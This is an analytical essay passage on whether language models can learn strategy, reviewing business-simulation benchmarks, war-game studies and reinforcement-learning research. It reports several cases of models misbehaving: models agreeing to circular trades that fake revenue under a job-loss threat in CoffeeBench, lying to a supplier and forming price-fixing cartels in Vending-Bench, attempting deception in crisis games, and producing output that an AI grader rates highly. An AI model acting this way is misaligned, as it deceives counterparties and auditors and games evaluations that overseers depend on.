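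Fantasy football offers a small example of models acting on their predictions. Players choose a team of real footballers and score points based on how those footballers perform each week. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap but elite humans still hold the edge* (2026) examined seven teams run on chatbots' instructions. Over the first eight weeks of the season, the teams averaged 499 points, close to the human average of 502 but about 75 points behind the top 1,000 players. Like the best players, the chatbots didn't keep changing their teams. They were worse at choosing a captain, whose points count double, and they lost more points than the typical player by leaving the footballers who earned them on the bench.

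Real footballers don't play differently because a chatbot picked them, and Kickstarter backers didn't know that anyone was ranking the projects. But in a price war, a rival's response changes the market that a company was trying to predict. Csaszar and colleagues say their test left out such reactions, as well as outcomes that depend on how well a firm carries out its own plan.

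## How well do models run a venture or face a rival over many moves?

Unlike the Kickstarter contest, a simulated business can test whether a model can choose a strategy, carry it out over months or years of simulated time, and change it when customers, suppliers or rivals respond. If the business fails, the model may not have known a good strategy, but it may also have forgotten what it had learned or carried out a good plan badly. Neither forgetting nor poor execution would be much evidence that models can't learn strategy from the written record.

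### An old product and a new one

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At first, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two.

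Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition cuts into sales of the old battery, whatever the player does. Supercapacitors need several years of steady research before many customers want them, but demand can then grow very quickly. A player who ignores them can earn good profits and still end up with a shrinking company, while one who spends too much on them too early runs out of money. The company fires any player who loses money three years running or whose sales fall far short of their forecasts, which ends the simulation.

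Many teaching materials explain how to win Back Bay Battery, so Allen and McDonald changed the names of the company, its products and its customers, and rewrote the introduction. Of the six models they tested, four could describe Back Bay Battery in detail when asked about it by name, but none could give useful advice about the simulation when given only its new name. A model that reads the whole disguised briefing might still recognise the situation.

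The simulation doesn't tell players what to maximise. Allen and McDonald scored each run on total profit (P), total revenue (R) and final-year revenue from supercapacitors (S), and set each measure to 0 for the worst run and 1 for the best:

score = (P + R + S) / 3

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, did best. It beat the average of 249 MBA students, as did o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were stronger on most other tests, fell below the student average. So did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which the researchers added in December 2025. The benchmark's website, *BBB Benchmark*, described the same decline in March 2026. These results don't cover the leading models of late 2026, which may or may not share the weakness.

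The later models made good profits but almost gave up on supercapacitors. In one run GPT-5 paused all research on them, citing long lead times and a poor fit with market demand. Established companies have often dismissed new technologies for these reasons. Clayton Christensen, who co-wrote the simulation, became famous for a theory about this pattern. GPT-5's training data must have included many accounts of the theory, so the model probably had the relevant idea. It may have failed to recognize that the idea applied, or it may have treated profit as the goal.

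If profit was the goal, the later models did better than their scores suggest. Suppose a cautious player scores 0.9 for profit, 0.2 for revenue and 0 for supercapacitors, while a balanced player scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. With equal weights, the balanced player wins by 0.50 to 0.37. The cautious player would win if profit counted for more than about 54% of the score and the other two measures shared the rest equally.

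Allen and McDonald tested this explanation by telling the models to focus on the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, and still did worse than the best of the smaller models had done without the hint. With the hint, o3-mini did much worse because it neglected the old battery, lost money and got fired early. A misunderstanding about the goal therefore explains only part of the failure. The models seem to have found it harder to judge how much to spend, and when, than to see that the new technology mattered. The right timing depends on the particular company's figures, although a book can explain the general dilemma.

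The students had an advantage too. Their course covered new technologies and how they disrupt established firms, so they probably expected supercapacitors to become important. A manager who always backs the new product will do well in a simulation designed to teach that lesson, but could do badly in the real world, where plenty of promising technologies never take off. A second version of the simulation, in which supercapacitors never find a market, would help distinguish good judgement from a habit of backing new products.

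### A software company for 500 days

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had each model run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The model wrote programs to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients, and it could search 19 tables of company records. It couldn't see how satisfied customers were or how much they would pay, so it had to infer both from sales, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network. Customers' tastes changed, the economy went up and down, and a competitor responded to the company's product improvements by raising customers' expectations.

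Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times, and only three models ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. A simple program that followed fixed rules made $15.8 million. It kept its prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers, and bought computing capacity to match recent use.

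The comparison favored the program. Chen and colleagues tried many settings for it and reported the best, which gave it something like practice in this market, whereas each model had to learn about the market while running the company. The result still shows that a simple strategy could work well here and that no model found one as good. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a player could make as much as $2.2 billion.

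The best runs also make the models look more dependable than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. All three runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulation's chance events, so the difference must have come largely from the model's choices. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through one run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. Fable 5's result is also hard to interpret because, in the results Chen and colleagues first published in June 2026, it had refused some requests and Opus 4.8 had sometimes answered in its place.

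The better models were better at finding out which advertising worked. Each group of customers responded best to a particular channel, and a company choosing channels at random would have spent 20% of its advertising money on the best one. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 spent more than 20% on the best channel, while three of the weakest models spent less. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead much more accurately, and wrote more plans in their notes for what to do if something went wrong.

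The researchers had invented the market, so no model could have learned from a book which advertising channel to use. Every model had presumably learned that a company should advertise where it gets the most customers for its money, but the weaker ones didn't identify that channel from their own sales records. CEO-Bench requires the skill at experimenting that Lampinen and colleagues' network learned from records, but in a much messier setting. By mid-2026, only a few models had much of that skill.

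Chen and colleagues also ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside Claude Code and Codex, which are mainly programming tools. Both took fewer actions per simulated day and made less money. Changing the tool doesn't change the text a model was trained on, so day-to-day execution must account for a large part of the score.

In a shorter, 50-day version of the test, no model finished with more money than it started with. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are weak even at short-term goals. But research in this simulation can take weeks to pay off, and a start-up with no customers might reasonably still be losing money after 50 days. The fixed program's balance on day 50 would be a useful comparison.

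### Do models forget, or fail to learn?

Running a company for a year produces far more text than a model can keep in its context, so the software around the model has to drop some of it. In CEO-Bench, the software cleared the history at the start of each simulated week and kept only a file of the model's own notes. If a model didn't write down why it had chosen a strategy, that reason was no longer in its context the next week.

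In Collinear AI's *YC-Bench*, which simulates a start-up's first year, only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. How much a model used its notes was the strongest predictor of success, although this may be because better models take more notes. Failing to spot clients who acted in bad faith accounted for 47% of bankruptcies.

In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models benefit from experience if they can record it. Eighteen models ran online shops for a simulated year and bought stock from suppliers whose bargaining followed fixed rules. Each model could keep up to 20 notes, which the software never deleted, and could use them to record the lowest price a supplier had accepted. In 8,647 cases, a model bought a product again from the same honest supplier, and across these purchases 16 of the 18 models showed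 no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on.

A buyer who paid 40 yuan for a lamp in March would normally offer 38 in April. Many books on negotiation give this kind of advice, and the models could record what they had paid, but they don't seem to have routinely used one deal to improve the next. This resembles the knowing-doing gap, except that the lesson came from the models' own experience.

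A model can still make a lot of money without this habit. GPT-5.6 Sol turned ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, the most of any model, although it ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but made only a middling profit. The final balance is therefore a poor guide to which skills a model has.

People did much better than models in a similar simulation. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models sell products online for a simulated year, testing each model with two different sets of supporting software. The simulation used demand records for 98,843 real products. The best combination of model and software used Qwen3.7-Max and finished with about ¥59,500 on average. Three people who had never run an online shop averaged ¥217,600.

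The people acted in every one of the twice-daily sessions, while Qwen3.7-Max acted in only 22% of sessions during its least active month. Inactivity was only part of the problem. With the simpler software, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in at least 99% of sessions every month but finished with only ¥40,900.

Product choice and pricing may also help explain the gap. The average order was a little over ¥60 in both the people's shops and Qwen3.7-Max's, and both kept nearly 50 products on sale. But the people sold about five times as many items, at a lower profit margin. They probably chose more popular products, priced them lower, or were quicker to replace products that had stopped selling, all of which are basic retail advice. With only three people, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is probably too wide to be due to luck.

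### Rivals that bargain and collude

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a market where other firms could negotiate. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers traded coffee for 90 simulated days. The model under test ran one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. Sonnet 5.5 was also tested as the roaster and earned the most, averaging about $15,900 in net income. GPT-6 Astra averaged $14,400, but with only three runs each, the gap was too small to show which model was better. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with $5,600. A program with fixed rules earned $3,200 and beat three of the eight models.

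| Simulation | Best model | Fixed program | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench (best run) | $12.6 million | $15.8 million | $2.2 billion (rough ceiling) |
| MerchantBench (average) | ¥59,500 | ¥24,500 | ¥217,600 (human beginners) |
| CoffeeBench (average) | $15,900 | $3,200 | About $30,000 (optimistic ceiling) |

All the models in CoffeeBench kept their full history until it approached a million tokens, then summarized it themselves. Sonnet 5.5 still earned over six times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the amount of text a model could keep doesn't explain the differences in earnings.

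Bargaining explains some of them. On average, Sonnet 5.5 offered farmers 15% less than they asked for, while the other models offered 2% to 9% less. The farmers rejected more of Sonnet 5.5's offers but then lowered their asking prices, so it paid about $4 a kilogram when others paid $5 to $7. Low offers are one of the best-known negotiating tactics, and Opus 5.5 could no doubt have explained it. Since the farmers were copies of Sonnet 5.5, we don't know whether the tactic would work as well on a real farmer, who might sell elsewhere or take offence.

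Another comparison separates strategy from execution. When Sugiura and colleagues had Sonnet 5.5 reason less before each action, its profit margin fell only slightly, from 52% to 48%, but it sold less than half as much coffee and earned far less. It still bought at low prices and sold at high ones, but it did much less of the routine work needed to earn income from them.

Leading models still have trouble with this kind of work. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models manage 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Stock took three days to arrive and could expire, and each visit to refill a machine cost money. Four of the five models, including at least one of Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse than a program with fixed rules for controlling stock. The models tried impossible actions, committed to too much stock, and often failed to use feedback to improve their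 policy.

CoffeeBench also included an experiment on cheating. Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that they would lose their jobs unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, more than any model had earned without a target. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, so that each could record $30,000 in sales. When another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the firms made such a trade in all three runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro also agreed in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed in two. Sonnet 5.5 always refused, once replying that the revenue would have no real economic substance.

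Auditors have long known about circular trades like these, so GPT-6 Astra could have learned the trick from descriptions of accounting fraud. It could also have worked out the trick from the rules in its prompt, since in a later experiment it explained which accounting rule made a similar trade profitable. Either way, it found a method nobody had suggested, and the possibility of doing so is what makes real-world goals different from chess. Adding one sentence to the prompt, either prohibiting fraud or warning of an audit, stopped the inflated trades.

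Models have behaved similarly in the Vending-Bench tests, in which they run simulated vending machines for a year. Andon Labs, which makes the tests, reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so it could dictate his prices. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

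In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It may have broken the deal deliberately, since a firm profits by undercutting rivals who keep to an agreed price, or it may have lost track of the agreement. The prices alone don't show which. Opus 5 won with an average final balance of $11,182.

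The makers estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year in the standard version, Vending-Bench 2, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Nobody seems to have actually earned that much. The standard version also has no competing machines, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Real shops and paid work

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in a San Francisco office, according to IntuitionLabs. By August, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines and had tried six models on them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in total sales but notes that this is not profit.

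In a newspaper's offices, one AI agent ran a real kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism, they started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. These were obviously bad purchases, and the model could probably have explained why. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which may have made the agents too eager to please to run a shop profitably. If so, the failure came from later training and not from a gap in the written record.

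Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. An agent named Luna runs a shop with human staff and a three-year lease, according to *Reality*, from the podcast Latent Space. Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, reports that another agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on an event it had justified as publicity. The agents' strategy is hard to judge without knowing the costs or how a human manager would have done in the same shop. A shop run by an AI also attracts customers and reporters who would ignore an ordinary one.

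The Remote Labor Index shows more clearly how well models do real work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

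A freelancer starts with a client's brief, so the index doesn't test whether a model can decide which product to make or which market to enter. But the improvement is relevant to why models fail at business. If poor execution is the main problem, scores on simulated businesses should soon rise steeply too, even if developers add no text about strategy to the training data. If models learn to do most freelance projects well but still neglect new products and overpay suppliers, the problem is more likely to be strategic judgement.

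### Crises and war-games

An opponent in a war-game is trying to make the player's plan fail, while a rival coffee roaster wants the same customers. War-games are also closest to the older written record, much of which is about war, from Clausewitz to the literature on nuclear deterrence.

A player has to understand the position before any of that reading can help. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took questions from a Chinese war-gaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles. On the questions that tested understanding of a battlefield from images and reports, people scored 79.9 and the best model scored 58.2. The best model was fairly good at judging where units were in relation to one another, scoring 71% against 80% for people. But no model scored above 38% on questions about the overall situation, while people scored 86%. The models were already fairly old when the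 test appeared in June 2025, and newer ones are much better with images. The scores therefore mainly show that models of that time couldn't understand the position, and don't show how well they would have played if they could.

Games described in words avoid this problem. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which five models played out a 14-day crisis. In each game, eight copies of a model represented different countries and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war. All five models tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and none calmed the crisis during a game. The researchers found no predictable pattern in when the models escalated, so the models were probably not applying a doctrine, since even a bad one would have made them more consistent.

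Newer models seem to play much more thoughtfully. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put several leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, in simulated nuclear crises. Without being told to, the models predicted their opponents' moves, considered what their opponents expected of them, attempted deception and changed strategy with experience. The study suggests that they learned this from human writing, including works on strategy. The models also had distinct styles. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient and skilful in open-ended crises but vulnerable when a deadline encouraged nuclear gambles. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its targets even as it escalated to full-scale nuclear war.

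This is some of the best evidence that models can use strategic ideas from text in a contest they haven't seen before. Unlike Meta's CICERO, which learned the negotiation game Diplomacy partly by playing against itself, these models had no known training in the crises they faced. It is less clear how much they reasoned about their particular opponent.

According to the study, the models' play strongly supports several theories of conflict, including Thomas Schelling's account of how leaders make threats believable by committing themselves and Herman Kahn's picture of escalation as a ladder. But the models had almost certainly read about both. If they follow Kahn's ladder because they have read Kahn, their play is no evidence that he was right about how governments behave. Their play would also look much the same whether they understood their opponents or were repeating what they had read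 about how opponents act.

Successful predictions don't settle this either, because the opponents were models trained on many of the same books. A model could predict its opponent's move by working out what its own would be. Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. If an opponent escalates on 70% of its turns, always predicting escalation will be right 70% of the time, so a model that is right 72% of the time has learned very little about that opponent.

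An opponent that doesn't follow standard strategy would make a better test. Researchers could program one that backs down whenever it is winning, or that values a worthless island above its capital. A model that relies on doctrine would keep mispredicting this opponent in the same way, while a model that reasons about its opponent should start out just as wrong but improve during the game. Human opponents would also work, especially experienced officers who know the doctrine and would try to exploit a player who follows it too closely.

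## What does learning from consequences add to learning from text?

A model that expects every opponent to follow the books can discover its mistake only by facing one that doesn't, which never happens in pretraining. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think AI systems should learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

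### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that a system can become competent at many tasks by imitating people. They doubt that imitation can take it beyond people in fields such as mathematics and science, because good human text is running out and doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made. They want agents that act for months or years, observe the results and adjust.

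Silver and Sutton also object to scoring a model's answers by expert judgment alone. An expert who marks a cake recipe after only reading it is guessing how the cake will taste, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted, which Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward. An agent trained on the expert's marks can't discover a recipe that the expert underrates. Similarly, a model trained on consultants' marks for business plans will learn what consultants like, while one trained on profits could find a plan that the consultants would have rejected.

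Silver and Sutton argue that a model without such contact with the world would only repeat what people already believe. If it had learned from the thinking of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. The example resembles Felin and Holweg's imaginary model of 1633, but Silver and Sutton draw a different conclusion. They expect an AI that can run experiments to correct the errors in its training text, as people did.

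In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton went further, saying that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He said they learn from examples of what somebody did in a situation. In his view, the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds. He added that models don't change when something unexpected happens, though they would if they were learning from their predictions.

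### What text already contains

Sutton's description leaves out the many texts that record what happened after someone acted. About half the words in a negotiation transcript are the other side's replies, and a laboratory report contains the results as well as the method. Pretraining also trains a model to predict these replies and results, so the model can learn from text what tends to follow an action.

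But the actions are other people's, and they may have known something the model doesn't, like the expert in Ortega and colleagues' example of the two boxes. So a narrower version of Sutton's claim seems right, which is that text can't show a model the consequences of its own choices, made with the information it has.

Sutton also pointed out that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. New employees become useful by learning about their own company and its clients, not about average ones. This is probably his best argument for strategy. A model can read every book on bargaining and still have to find out what price a particular supplier will accept.

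Patel suggested that text gives a model a starting point from which it can learn by experience. An agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. An agent that guesses at random will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If it has learned from text to choose correctly 80% of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115), which is frequent enough for reinforcement learning to work.

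Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge need not do harm but in practice always had, because researchers became attached to it and then lost to methods that learned from experience alone. AlphaZero, which used no human games, was stronger than its predecessor AlphaGo. But one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, the mathematics program AlphaProof, did start from human knowledge. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then learned mostly from experience, generating 100 million more through practice.

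Learning from consequences alone, without learning from text first, is probably harder in business than in chess. Two chess programs that move at random will finish their games, and one of them will sometimes win. A company that sends random emails will almost never make a sale.

The two men also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to start by copying its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Even if he is right about intelligence in general, squirrels lack skills such as borrowing money and forming alliances, which people learn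 from each other.

### A player that needed both

Meta's 2022 AI system CICERO shows what each kind of learning contributed in one game, Diplomacy. Seven players command the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. Meta had records of about 125,000 online games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages.

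A player trained only by imitation was fairly weak and easy to fool. An opponent could write that they were glad it had agreed to move its army out of Paris. In the human games, people wrote such messages only after an agreement, so the player might leave Paris even though it had agreed to nothing and the move was a blunder.

Self-play alone failed in a different way. In 2021, Meta trained a program without any human games on a version of Diplomacy that has no messages. It became superhuman when there were only two players, but in the full game it developed a style of play that was incompatible with that of programs that had learned from people. How good a move is can depend on the other players' habits.

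CICERO's planner used both. In simplified form, it chose an action a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a human player would choose the action, Q(a) is how well the planner expects it to turn out, and λ sets how closely the planner keeps to human habits. Suppose the imitator gives a 90% probability to leaving Paris and 10% to staying, but the planner values staying 3 points higher. With λ equal to 1, the probability of staying rises from 10% to about 69%. With a very large λ, CICERO would just imitate people.

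CICERO learned to evaluate and choose moves through self-play, and a language model wrote messages to fit its plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than twice its human opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Practice made a large difference here, but Diplomacy has fixed rules. A computer can work out exactly what happens when two armies enter the same province, so CICERO could practise moves without human players. It learned how people talk from their messages, not from self-play. No part of a business that decides who wins can be simulated that exactly.

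### Is one company really one lesson?

The sceptics' argument about data leaves developers with a dilemma, since real trials are slow and a simulator would already need the knowledge it is meant to teach. But a real trial can teach far more than its final result. Patel asked how an agent could learn to build a startup if its only reward came after ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate V of how well things will turn out and learns from every change in it:

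δ = V(new situation) − V(old situation)

If a founder puts the chance of selling the company for $1 billion at 1%, V, the expected payoff, is $10 million. If a large customer signs and the chance rises to 3%, V rises by $20 million, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the signing. Sutton added that an agent learns from everything it observes, not just from rewards. Three months of sales calls contain a lot of information about how customers react, even though they all concern one company.

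V is hard to get right. A chess program can learn it from millions of finished games, but a new founder has no past companies to learn from. If V is too high for companies with famous investors, the agent will learn to pursue famous investors. An agent might get a reasonable first estimate of V from the written record, despite the record's biases, and correct it by experience. This would combine learning from text with learning from consequences, much as CICERO did.

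Developers could also run many trials at once. Running 10,000 small online businesses at a time, each for three months on a budget of $10,000, would produce 40,000 results in a year for $400 million, which is expensive but possible. Sutton notes that digital systems can share what each copy learns, whereas every child has to start again. But the businesses would compete with one another for the same customers, and the method wouldn't work for wars or for ventures that take ten years.

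### Practising in a simulator

A simulator can help a model choose better plans even when its scores are very misleading. Suppose the real differences between plans and the simulator's random errors both follow bell curves of the same width. A model tries 1,000 plans in the simulator and keeps the one with the highest score. Measured in standard deviations of the real differences, that plan will appear about 4.6 better than average and will really be about 2.3 better. If the errors are three times as wide as the real differences, the chosen plan will appear about 10 standard deviations better and will really be about 1 better.

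Systematic errors in a simulator do more damage than random ones. If simulated customers never leave after a price rise, a model trained on them will learn to raise prices, and more training will strengthen the habit. Language models can play the customers, as they play rival firms in some business simulations, and this makes the simulator more flexible. But the model being trained then practises against what other models have learned about people from text, including those models' misconceptions.

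Silver and Sutton acknowledge that practice in games has not led to general ability. Reinforcement learning produced programs that beat people at backgammon, Go and StarCraft, which are closed problems with one precise reward, but this success didn't extend to open problems with many vague rewards. Researchers largely turned to human text because it covered many more tasks.

Simulators are more promising for teaching habits than facts. A model could practise in hundreds of invented markets with different customers, costs and rivals, so that nothing it memorised about one would help in the next. To do well, it would have to test prices, keep notes and use each deal to improve the next, which models running simulated businesses have often failed to do. Lampinen and colleagues' small network needed that kind of variety to learn how to experiment. Schmied and colleagues found that practice made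 small models explore more, which is a modest success along these lines.

### Using the past as a set of trials

The outcomes of a vast number of past events are known, so a developer can hide one, ask a model to predict it and reward the model according to what happened. *Future-as-Label* (2026) presents this as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming, since predictions can be scored without experts once the events have happened. It reports substantially better predictions and better calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen closer to 70% of the time.

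The reward is usually the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. The model therefore does best by reporting what the evidence supports, even though any single outcome may depend on luck.

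In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. In a second experiment, they added about 100,000 computer-generated questions. The model saw news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. It saw each question only once, in chronological order, because it would otherwise have learned the answers. All 1,265 test questions came after the training questions had been resolved.

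| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Trained on 10,000 questions | 0.199 |
| Trained on about 110,000, average of seven answers | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. The first 10,000 questions lowered the score by 0.016. Adding 100,000 more and averaging seven answers lowered it by only a further 0.009. The generated questions may have been less useful than the real ones, but these results don't suggest that a model could match the market's accuracy just by practising on more questions of the same kind.

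The way training scales the model's scores turned out to matter a great deal. In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the average for that question. The standard version also divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose an event is 90% likely and the model gives two answers, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, 100% scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, 90% scores better by 0.19. On average, 90% is the better answer, because 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. Dividing by the spread gives both margins the same weight, so training favours 100%, which scores better nine times out of ten, and this pushes the model towards certainty.

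Turtel and colleagues found this in practice. Without extra safeguards, standard GRPO produced a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. When they removed the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, although the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese. A planner trained with the same flaw would learn to prefer plans that usually do slightly better but occasionally ruin the company.

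### Learning where to look

Turtel and colleagues supplied the evidence for their model's forecasts, but a strategist also has to decide what to find out. Two papers from October 2026 include that decision in the training. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model search a news archive, read articles and forecast the same event on several dates, using only the articles available by each date, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. The events all took place after the release of the model, GLM-4.5-Air, so their outcomes couldn't have been in its original training data.

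On 230 later events, the outcome the model rated most likely was correct 41.6% of the time before training and 50.5% after. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score is for questions with several possible answers and isn't comparable with the one above. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the untrained model. On a second set of questions, FutureX, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9%.

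Ye and colleagues show that a forecaster's losses come from missing available evidence and from drawing the wrong probability from the evidence it has. They paired the evidence found by one version of the model with the judgement of another, and found that training had improved both evidence-gathering and judgement. Practising forecasts of the same event from several dates also worked better than practising from one. These extra tasks don't add new events, so four forecasts of one election show how evidence builds up but provide only one result.

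In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with web search limited to pages from before each question's cutoff. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better), a difference too small to mean much. If these were all yes-or-no questions, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so neither model's probabilities would have been of much use. The more impressive result is that the Qwen model matched Opus at about 5% of the cost.

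These gains came from a few thousand events, far fewer than the sceptics thought a model would need. But the models had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. A few thousand outcomes can evidently improve the judgement of a model that has already learned about elections and oil prices from text, but they couldn't have taught it basic concepts such as what an election is.

What a model learns from consequences may also carry over to other tasks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions made from news stories, and it became competitive with much larger models. Its calibration also improved on tests unlike its training questions. A strategist who is less overconfident in general would make fewer reckless plans.

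### What past events can't teach

A model that has read about Waterloo can't practise predicting who won. The questions have to be about events after its training cutoff, or events so obscure that it doesn't remember them, which rules out most of history. Slow strategies are ruled out too. Ye and colleagues had seven months of events, and a plan that takes ten years won't produce a result in that time. Developers could get round these limits by pretraining a model only on old books and then having it forecast the following decades, but it would have much less text to learn from.

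The past also shows only what happened to the plans that people chose. If a company cut its prices and failed, a model can learn to predict that failure, but the archive doesn't show what would have happened if the company had followed the model's own plan, such as keeping prices high and opening a second shop. Forecasting practice therefore trains a model to judge plans more directly than it trains it to make them, and it does not remove confounding. The questions are drawn from news coverage, so obscure failures are likely to be missing here too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them, and strategies usually take the same long written form.

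A well-trained judge could still help train a planner by supplying the estimate V that Sutton's method requires. The planner would propose a step, the judge would estimate how much it improved the chance of success, and training would reward the planner accordingly. Silver and Sutton's objection would then apply again, because the planner would be learning from predicted results instead of actual ones. It might learn to write plans that the judge rates highly, whether or not they would work. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 review of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a similar problem in which the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. Checking a sample of plans against real results would limit the problem, but each check would have to wait for those results.

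### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

The remaining way out of the dilemma is to have models practise on short tasks with clear answers, such as proofs and programs, and hope that the skills carry over to long, vague ones. A model that has solved thousands of hard problems may have learned to break a goal into parts, recognise when an approach is failing and start again, habits that would also be useful in a company.

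Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that researchers first developed reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming, and that these models are now useful in many other fields. The skills themselves may have carried over, or developers may have used the same training method again in each new field. Practice on proofs could teach a model strategy only if skills carry over. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job.

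Sutton is more pessimistic. He says nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well. Gradient descent finds a solution to the problems the network has seen, and if several would work, it may find one that fails on other problems. He thinks that when a network does generalise well, researchers have usually adjusted the system until it did.

Recent evidence on open-ended work mostly supports the doubters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their group's first tests of leading AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Research differs from business strategy, but both require choosing a worthwhile problem and deciding when to give up on an approach. Allen and McDonald's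 battery simulation also supports the doubters, since some models that were stronger on other tests did worse there than a small, older one.

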